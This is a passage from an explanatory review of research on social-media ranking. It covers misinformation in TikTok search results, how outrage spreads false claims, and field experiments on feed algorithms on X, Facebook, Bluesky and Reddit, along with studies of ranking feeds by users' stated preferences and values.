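Shorts recommendations moved away from political subjects, much as TikTok's moved away from vaccines and climate change, but TikTok kept recommending videos about US politics. The difference could come from the platform, the country or the subject. Neither Shorts audit checked whether the videos were accurate. Replacing election videos with entertainment reduces exposure to false claims about the election, but it also reduces exposure to accurate reports.

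### When people go looking

Some people find false videos by searching for them. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a search affects the results. In May 2026 they created 30 TikTok accounts with the same profile, a 45-year-old woman in the United States, and had them search for breast cancer information. Some accounts used clinical terms, such as "core needle biopsy breast". Others looked for other patients' experiences. The rest looked for alternative medicine or ways to avoid standard care, with searches such as "breast swelling herbal remedies" and "refused chemo breast cancer".

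The searches returned 9,020 results, of which 7,199 were about cancer. A language model with vision looked for misinformation in a screenshot from each video:

| Type of search | Possible misinformation: noticing symptoms | Possible misinformation: during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' experiences | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The amount of misinformation depended on whether the search looked for an alternative to standard care. Everyday language did not explain the difference, since searches for other patients' experiences returned the least misinformation. The exact percentages are uncertain because a single screenshot can miss a false claim later in a video, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

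TikTok also ranks search results, so the person searching isn't solely responsible for the gap. Someone who types "breast swelling herbal remedies" hasn't asked for false information, and TikTok could put a doctor's explanation first. Possible misinformation appeared throughout the results for these searches, so the ranking seems to have done little to separate good advice from bad. There may also have been few accurate videos about herbal remedies to choose from, and the study can't show how many TikTok passed over.

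### Outrage as a route for false claims

False claims might also spread the way rage bait does, by making people angry enough to react and share. The writer of a false story can make it as infuriating as they like because, unlike an honest reporter, they aren't limited to what happened.

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unreliable sources provoke more outrage than reliable ones and whether outrage leads people to share. It defined outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong. The data covered about 1.06 million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, from 2017 and from August 2020 to February 2021. Links were classed by the reliability of the website rather than by checking each article.

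Links to unreliable sources drew more angry reactions on Facebook and more outraged responses on Twitter than links to reliable sources did. On average across four Twitter comparisons, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.86 times as high for unreliable sources. If 20% of responses to reliable links contained outrage, about 32% of responses to unreliable links would. The pattern also appeared in comparisons of reliable and unreliable links posted by the same users, so it doesn't only reflect different audiences.

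They then ran an experiment in which 730 people saw 20 headlines, some true and some false, and said how likely they would be to share each one. People were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, and this effect was about the same for true and false headlines. In a second experiment, 745 people judged whether headlines were accurate, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they did. False stories therefore seem to benefit from outrage mainly because they provoke more of it. If so, reminding people to think about accuracy may not help much, because some people share stories to express a moral view.

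McLoughlin and colleagues did not measure ranking, but their Facebook data provide indirect evidence about it. Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking in September 2020. In data mostly from after that change, links with more angry reactions still got more shares, so the weight on that reaction can't fully explain the connection. Other parts of the ranking, such as predicted comments and shares, could still have contributed.

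Angry reactions can spread a false story even when they come from people who know it is false. Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) notes that an algorithm may promote an article because people are outraged that it contains misinformation. For example, if a post claims that a town will ban bicycles and a hundred residents reply furiously that this is nonsense, a feed that rewards replies could show the post to people in the next town.

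*Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) used a language model to sort 264,737 tweets about COVID-19 into those that supported a false claim and those that opposed one. The tweets opposing false claims were slightly angrier. In a random pair with one tweet of each kind, the opposing tweet would score higher for anger about 55% of the time. The model was about 83% accurate in tests, and the tweets all date from 2020 and 2021. But even a small difference in this direction makes anger a poor guide to accuracy, and a platform that demoted angry posts would also demote many corrections.

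The two studies are compatible, because McLoughlin and colleagues measured outrage in responses to unreliable sources, and some of those responses may have been corrections. Neither study covers video. It seems plausible that outrage helps spread false videos about migration or politics, but less plausible for those about honey and lemon juice, which probably spread through hope, curiosity and a wish to help relatives.

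### Telling the causes apart

Pecher and colleagues' audit partly separates the effects of ranking from those of search and supply, although they didn't design it for that purpose. Every account that took the anti-vaccine side found 25 suitable videos through TikTok's search, but the For You feed then recommended almost nothing on the subject. TikTok's feed was therefore probably a less important route to false claims about vaccines than its search box in the United States in September 2025, at least for accounts that also liked cooking. Flat-Earth believers' feeds, by contrast, did supply more of what they had searched for.

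Creators' contribution is harder to isolate. A study could follow channels like Dr. Navarro's after a platform stopped paying them. If they posted fewer false videos while their reach per video stayed the same, the payments rather than ranking would have been keeping up the supply of false videos.

Audience demand is the hardest thing to measure with artificial accounts, because researchers decide what the accounts like. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a way to study one small part of it, in which artificial users read news or misinformation on other websites before opening YouTube's homepage. This can test whether YouTube responds to signs of interest from other sites, but it can't measure how many real people have that interest.

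William Brady, one of McLoughlin's co-authors, said in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024) that algorithms and human psychology are both to blame. He is likely right, but how much each contributes probably varies by subject and platform. The most direct evidence that ranking adds to false content is still Facebook's own test, which changed the ranking but not the creators or the audience. Reducing the boost for posts likely to be reshared cut the spread of false claims about politics and health. TikTok or YouTube could run a similar test on health videos by giving less weight to predicted watch time for a random group of users and having fact-checkers compare what they saw with what other users saw.

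## Field experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers have run field experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and Bluesky, mostly to study political attitudes rather than belief in false claims. Each of the five experiments below randomly assigned volunteers to different feeds. Because people didn't choose their feeds, any differences between the groups at the end were probably caused by the feeds.

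### Switching ranking off

During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, and the results came out in 2023. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the newest-first feed substantially changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less, but it didn't detectably change their political attitudes or polarization.

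Other experiments on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them detectably changed polarization either.

This is good evidence that a few months without ranking doesn't change people's politics, but weaker evidence that ranking never influenced them, because the participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment.

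### Switching ranking on

In 2023 X let users switch between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed of posts from accounts they followed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who took the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

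Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the newest-first one. Some therefore had to turn ranking on, some had to turn it off, and the rest kept their existing feed and served as comparison groups. The effects below are in standard deviations. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

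| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement with it | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. The changes seemed to be mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

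The test of switching ranking off had 3,759 participants, three times as many as the test of switching it on, so a small sample can't explain its null result.

### Why the effects didn't reverse

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in both the newest-first and ranked feeds of some participants. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the newest-first feeds and 11% in the ranked ones, which fits with how rarely Reuters appeared in the ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts were more common in both feeds.

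The ranked feed also affected whom people followed. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found earlier.

Suppose a woman's newest-first feed contains 100 posts a day, 15 of them from conservative accounts. She tries the ranked feed, discovers three conservative activists who together post 12 times a day, and follows them. When she goes back to the newest-first feed, she still sees the activists' posts, so 27 of its 112 daily posts come from conservative accounts, or 24%, up from 15%.

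The measured change was about that large. After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' newest-first feeds, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. Among people who had started on newest-first, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to ranking than for those who stayed on newest-first, a relative increase of 60%. The groups' feeds hadn't differed in this way before the experiment.

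This could also explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, where people may have kept following accounts that ranking had helped them find. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't test that, and the platforms, years and survey questions all differed.

Another possibility is that people who choose a newest-first feed respond differently to ranking. Participants who had chosen one were older, more educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but personality could still matter. A cleaner test would randomly give some new users a ranked feed and others a newest-first feed, then move everyone to newest-first.

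If followed accounts explain the result, studies that use a newest-first feed as the baseline miss part of what ranking does.

The experiment shows that X's ranking influenced some political opinions in 2023, but not that it did so by making people angry. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on who owns the platform and what its algorithm favours. A feed that promoted liberal activists might move opinion the other way.

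### Moving hostile political posts

Switching ranking on changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's exposure to only one kind of post, using a browser extension they built to rearrange X's ranked feed as it loaded.

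A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The system counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. The study lasted ten days, with three days of normal feeds followed by seven days of changes. It had two experiments, each with its own comparison group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

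Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They did so after the study and also in short surveys within the feed:

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
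| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

All the changes in warmth and emotion in the table are statistically significant. When the published version appeared in *Science*, Stanford University (2025) reported that reducing hostile posts had a similar effect on people in both parties.

The emotional effects didn't last. In the final survey, the groups no longer clearly differed in the emotions they reported for the past week. The feelings that Milli and colleagues recorded on Twitter may fade just as quickly.

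The two changes affected warmth almost equally, which is hard to reconcile with their sizes. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, which works out at about 17 hostile ones. Removing 91% of those means seeing about 15 fewer a day, while a 23% increase means seeing only about four more. The added posts may have been unusually upsetting, but the estimates are also imprecise. The effect of reducing hostile posts could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

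Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts didn't get more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore increase hostility just by showing people more politics. This analysis was exploratory, and the findings about replies on X suggest that more direct causes matter too.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so it's unlikely that many adjusted their answers to please the researchers. But the study can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted, because the researchers measured them the day after the experiment ended.

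### Three feeds on Bluesky

On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed for other people to use. A team led by William Brady, the psychologist who blamed both algorithms and human nature for spreading outrage, used this to build three feeds of its own. The study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

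- The engagement feed showed the posts each user was most likely to react to.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts, drawn from Bluesky's general stream.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also predicted engagement, but lowered political posts that were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and raised constructive ones.

The team defined a "super poster" as anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, about 1% of users. Google's Perspective software estimated how likely people were to find each post toxic or constructive.

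A pilot version of the third feed shows how gentle such a ranking can be. It left out the rule about frequent posters and used this formula, in which T is the estimated probability that a post is toxic and C the probability that it is constructive:

**score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C)**

Suppose a constructive post (C = 0.8, T = 0.1) has 1,000 likes. A toxic post (C = 0.1, T = 0.8) would need about 1,360 likes to outrank it. In the pilot, 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts were toxic. The formula reduced that share to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among all Bluesky posts sampled that week.

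In the main experiment, the engagement feed contained more political posts and more moral outrage than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed.

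This study provides some of the clearest evidence that engagement-based ranking amplifies outrage, because the researchers controlled the whole ranking system. The feeds couldn't contain a hidden boost for the platform's owner, a problem that complicated the earlier comparison on Twitter. Brady and colleagues also submitted the study as a Registered Report, so referees reviewed the plan before the experiment began.

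Bluesky was changing during those weeks. Activity grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined from September onwards expressed somewhat more moral outrage than earlier users. These changes don't undermine the comparison between feeds, because all three groups used Bluesky over the same period, but they may help explain why amplification grew after the election.

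### What Bluesky users thought and enjoyed

The main survey questions asked what participants believed about other people. Participants with the engagement feed thought that their network disliked the other party more than it really did. They also thought that other users were less tolerant of toxic posts than they were. The researchers had expected the opposite. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that people see others objecting to toxic posts and conclude that the community disapproves of such posts.

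The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study reacted to toxic posts. A small number of very active users may therefore determine what a much larger, mostly silent audience sees.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The survey asked, for example, whether they looked forward to using Bluesky and whether they planned to keep using it after the study.

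Brady told Kellogg Insight that people didn't leave the new feed out of boredom. The experiment is a poor test of that, because participants had to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week, so even bored participants had a reason to keep coming back. Participants' answers about enjoyment are more informative, but they don't show how much people would have used each feed if they had been free to leave.

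The diversified feed ranked posts lower if the software rated them as toxic, although Kellogg Insight describes it as only turning down the loudest accounts without judging content. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from limiting frequent posters. The feed favoured constructive posts but contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. Brady and colleagues found that about 10% of the posts rated constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified.

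### Five rankers for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition for new ranking systems, or "rankers". Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries and two systems of their own choosing on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension sent the posts in a person's feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared.

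- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and sound reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also lowered insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
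- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets on subjects the person had been seeing, up to 15% of the feed.

*Uprank Bridging* gives each post the average of six scores between 0 and 1, for reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Suppose a man writes a furious post about losing his job because of late trains, and insults everyone who works on the railway. His post scores 0.6 for reasoning, 0.9 for personal story and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.25. A polite question about the timetable scores 0.6 each for curiosity and respect and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.2, so the furious post ranks higher.

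*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same averages and subtracts penalties. Toxicity and insult each have a weight of 1/8, and moral outrage has a weight of 1/18. If the furious post scores 0.8 for toxicity, 0.8 for insult and 0.9 for outrage, it loses 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, which lowers its score to 0 and puts it below the polite question.

### A small fall in polarization

Overall, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table shows polarization and experience in standard deviations, and time in minutes a day. A negative figure for polarization is an improvement, while a negative figure for experience means people reported worse experiences on the platforms. Bold figures are statistically significant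 at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
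| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so the reduction was under 4%. The 1.5-degree change is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the change in the wider index is. The true change could plausibly be anything from a 3-degree fall to almost no change.

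The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes a false positive more likely. The polarization result wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests. But it deserves some confidence because all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X.

The gap seems to have narrowed about equally because people liked the other party more and because they liked their own party less, though neither change was significant on its own. Stray and colleagues treat their 1.5-degree narrowing as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees covers only feelings towards the other party. If half the narrowing came from warmer feelings towards the other party, the comparable figure would be about 0.75 degrees.

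The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news (even with *Add News*), empathy towards the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about whether that party supports it. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### Worse experiences on the platforms

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world.

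*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that posts from strangers may have displaced posts people valued. Displacement alone can't explain the decline, since *Diverse Approval* also inserted posts from elsewhere and didn't produce a clear decline.

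*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the best combination of results, with one of the two largest falls in polarization and no clear harm to people's experience. But the differences between rankers are uncertain, and this ranker's effect on polarization wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of *Uprank Bridging* alone. *Diverse Approval*, the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect. It relied on a language model's untested predictions of what each party would value, so the result is weak evidence about ranking by real people's approval.

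The researchers chose the goal for all the rankers without asking people what they wanted to see. People can reasonably dislike a feed that makes them a little less partisan by giving them more election news.

### Who stayed in the experiment

Far more people installed the extension than appear in the results:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week and completed a survey | 9,386 |
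| Answered the survey before the November election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The rankers can't have caused the first drop, because everyone kept their normal ranking for at least 14 days and these people removed the extension within a week. Stray and colleagues suspect that many were confused about when they would be paid. If the rankers had driven this many people away, it would be a serious problem, because the remaining participants would be those who liked the changes.

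The participants who dropped out later could have distorted the comparison, but people with new rankers completed the surveys at almost the same rate as people without them. The groups could still have lost different kinds of people, though the researchers found no sign of this after accounting for education, party, income and other characteristics.

It is harder to tell whether the results apply to most users. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people, and fewer than 4% ended up in the sample. People who let researchers read and rearrange their feeds for months may be unusually patient or trusting.

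### How much use a platform would lose

Companies often defend engagement-based ranking by pointing to how much more people use it. Here is how the experiments compare on that and on the other main outcomes:

| Experiment | Exposure | Attitudes | Enjoyment or mood | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, ranking off | Different political content | No detectable change | Not covered here | Fell |
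| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | More activists, less news | More conservative on some issues | No change in life satisfaction | Engagement rose |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 91% fewer hostile posts | Warmer towards the other party | Less anger and sadness while scrolling | No detectable change |
| Brady and colleagues, diversified feed compared with engagement feed | Less outrage and toxicity | More accurate view of whether others accept toxic posts | More enjoyment after the election | Minimum use required |
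| Stray and colleagues, five rankers | Depended on the ranker | Slightly less polarized | Slightly worse experiences | Up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit |

Time spent on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, or 11% of the three minutes that participants spent there on their computers. This is the most surprising result, since the rankers weren't trying to hold people's attention. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds, about 7%. Stray and colleagues conclude that not all platforms can be at the point where any social benefit must lose them business.

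The rise on X may be smaller than published, because the combined times for all five rankers are almost identical to those an appendix gives for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average across the five rankers would give a rise of 0.13 minutes on X and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. These changes are in the same directions as the published ones, but the rise on X is less than half as large.

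The study by Piccardi and colleagues had too few participants to rule out a drop in engagement that a company would notice. People shown fewer hostile posts visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the comparison group, and liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the gap in visits is nearly 3%, about as large as the drop in time spent that Facebook recorded ten days into its test of a partly chronological feed.

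None of the experiments measured advertising income, which could change by more or less than time spent. The longest lasted about six months, while Facebook's test of removing quality terms took two years to show a loss of activity. The evidence suggests that some redesigns would reduce use only slightly, at least on X, but a platform would need a larger and longer test to know.

### Phones, friends and creators

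The extensions used by Piccardi and by Stray worked only in desktop browsers. Someone who did 60% of their scrolling on a phone would have had the new ranking for only the other 40%. This probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking everywhere. The experiments with feeds on Bluesky and with the choice of feed on X didn't depend on a browser extension, so they avoid this limit.

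All five experiments also changed the feeds of only a small minority of users. If a woman's feed stops showing her insults about the other party, her brother's may still show them, and he can pass them on to her. If everyone's feed changed, he might have fewer to pass on. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that less polarized people share less polarizing material, which would add to the effect.

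Creators had no reason to adapt either. A politician gains almost nothing by writing more thoughtful posts for a few thousand people in an experiment. If Facebook adopted the same ranking for everyone, it might reward thoughtful posts, just as the parties that complained in 2018 said the ranking at that time rewarded negative ones.

Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to grow as creators adapt to the ranking, but adaptation could also reduce them. *Uprank Bridging* rewards personal stories and signs of respect, so creators might learn to put a touching anecdote before an attack. The formula with penalties would make this harder, but only if the software detected the attack. A platform could test whether creators adapt this way by changing the ranking throughout one country and tracking what the same creators post there and elsewhere.

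### The missing test of short video

None of the five experiments tested a feed of short videos like TikTok's. The extensions worked mainly by reading text. In the test by Stray and colleagues, photos and videos without text stayed where the platform had put them, even if hostile or false.

A similar experiment on short video would need software to analyse speech and images before each clip started. It would also have to account for watch time. Ranking a clip lower because viewers often insult each other over it might have little effect if the platform had chosen it because people watch it to the end.

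The Bluesky experiment gives one reason to expect larger effects on short video. Posts from accounts outside a user's network, which short-video feeds rely on heavily, were consistently more toxic than posts from inside it. Toxicity peaked at 15.8% outside the network and 10.0% inside. But how people respond to a toxic text post about an election may not predict how they respond to a cheerful video about a false cure, and none of these experiments measured whether people believed claims like that.

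## Studies that ask people what they want and rank by the answer

A platform can't ask each user about every post, as Milli and colleagues did. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day and answers one survey question a week gives an opinion on one post in 1,400. The platform would instead have to ask what people want in general, such as more local news, and use software to find posts that fit.

Asking people what they want and ranking posts by their answers can fail if people can't say what they want, or if the software doesn't find posts that match what they said. Four recent studies tested parts of this process, using hand-sorted posts, sliders, an interview and written instructions.

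### Sorting fifteen posts by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had people arrange feeds themselves instead of using software. They first surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

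People gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but their reactions showed no such preference. The researchers looked for people who reacted to low-quality news despite giving that kind of content one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 met the definition. This definition is loose, because splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave a post one coin had hardly rejected it.

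For the main study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of these people, aged 19 to 24. Each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described an ideal feed for that person, then put 15 posts in order and removed any that didn't belong. The researchers used fictional users so that participants would feel less pressure to look virtuous. The feeds therefore show what participants thought someone else should see, which may not be what they would choose for themselves.

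### How the overlap measure works

The comparison feed contained the same 15 posts, ordered by how much engagement they had received on Facebook. The researchers compared it with each participant's feed using rank-biased overlap, which averages the share of posts two feeds have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with more weight on the top of the feed. Identical feeds score 1.

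Suppose the engagement order of four posts is A, B, C, D, and a participant's order is C, A, D, B. These weights are chosen to keep the sums simple:

| Part of the feed | Engagement feed | Participant's feed | Share in common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | A | C | 0 | 1/2 |
| Top 2 | A, B | C, A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Top 3 | A, B, C | C, A, D | 2/3 | 1/8 |
| All 4 | A, B, C, D | C, A, D, B | 1 | 1/8 |

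The overlap is 0 + 0.125 + 0.083 + 0.125 = 0.33. Randomly shuffling the four posts would give an average overlap of about 0.47, because A or B would often land near the top. A score below that suggests the participant ranked popular posts lower than a random order would, on average.

Kim and colleagues found that their participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than random feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant's feed overlapped with the engagement feed less than about three-quarters of the random feeds did.

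The result depends heavily on the 15 posts, which the researchers chose to contrast reliable sources with unreliable ones and fact-checks with conspiracy theories. If the unreliable posts happened to be the popular ones, anyone sorting by reliability would produce a feed that overlapped very little with the engagement feed. Fifteen posts about gardening might give a different result. The engagement feed also wasn't personalized, so the study provides little evidence of how far TikTok's or X's ranking is from what a particular user wants.

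Four of the 20 participants built feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they imagined they worked for a social media company. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. Two people are too few to tell how common this is, but their choices show how someone can sincerely ask for accurate posts and still pick inaccurate ones.

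### Opposing views

Kim and colleagues found less reason to worry about echo chambers than Milli and colleagues did. In Kim's study, the participants' feeds leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right, but both mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources to a similar degree. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the fictional user wouldn't see only one kind of content.

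The researchers asked different questions in the two studies, so both results could be right. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time, and a person could say no to each tweet from the other political side and still believe a good feed should include both sides. Kim and colleagues asked people to design a whole feed for someone else, using posts they had already balanced politically.

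How a platform words its question could therefore affect how many opposing views people see. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions about their own feeds, building a feed from each answer, and seeing which feed people kept using.

### Sliders for nineteen values

Instead of judging posts one at a time, users of the system built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues set general priorities. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values, such as tradition, caring and power. The user has a slider for each value, which runs from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more) in steps of 0.25. The ranking formula is:

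**score = sum of (user's weight for a value × post's score for that value)**

If two posts tie, they stay in the order X gave them. The formula has the same form as X's, but it uses values in place of predicted reactions, and the user, not the company, chooses the weights.

Suppose a woman sets tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and power to −0.75, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a grandfather teaching children to ring church bells scores 5 for tradition and 2 for caring, so its total is 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. A manager's boast about how quickly his staff obey him scores 6 for power, so its total is 6 × −0.75 = −4.5.

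A third post says that bell-ringers are relics who should take up a proper hobby. The model scores it 0 for tradition, because it gives posts that contradict a value the same score as unrelated posts. If the post expresses none of her other chosen values, it ranks level with a weather forecast. The sliders can promote posts that express a value someone cares about, but they can't directly demote posts that attack it, which is a serious weakness for a user who wants to avoid rage bait.

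The labels are also imprecise. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the model on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled on a seven-level scale. The model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while one person's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so the model was about as reliable as a single person. For a value with a weight of 1, an error of one point could lift a post above many others.

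### Recognising the result

The researchers ran two experiments to test whether people could tell that a feed followed their values. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's own For You feed on X. Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and had to say which was which. They did this four times.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, and each comparison used one of that person's four strongest values. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. The researchers randomly limited each person to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or let them use all 19.

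| Experiment | Values used in the ranking | Correct answers | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (141 people) | One, from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| Second (250 people) | One, set by the user | 72.6% | 45% |
| Second (250 people) | More than one, set by the user | 61.5% | 23% |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers, so the last column estimates how often people recognised the feed, assuming they guessed whenever they couldn't tell. By this estimate, going from one value to several cut recognition by about half, and adding more made little further difference. The initial drop was statistically significant, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. Their planned test, which looked for a steady decline with each extra slider, found no clear trend.

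Some values were easier to spot than others. In the first experiment, people picked the right feed 90% of the time for caring but only 62% for independent action.

A feed that balances five values could suit someone well even if they find it hard to tell apart from other feeds, so lower recognition doesn't prove that a feed is worse. But people who can't see what their sliders have done will struggle to correct the settings.

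The experiments also didn't ask people which feed they preferred. Someone who turns caring up to the maximum might recognise the resulting feed at once and still dislike it because it is too earnest.

### A correlation near zero

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared X's order with the order people produced when they could use all 19 sliders. Across 188 feeds from 47 people, the average correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.06. Tau is the share of post pairs that two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.06 means the feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs and disagreed on 47%.

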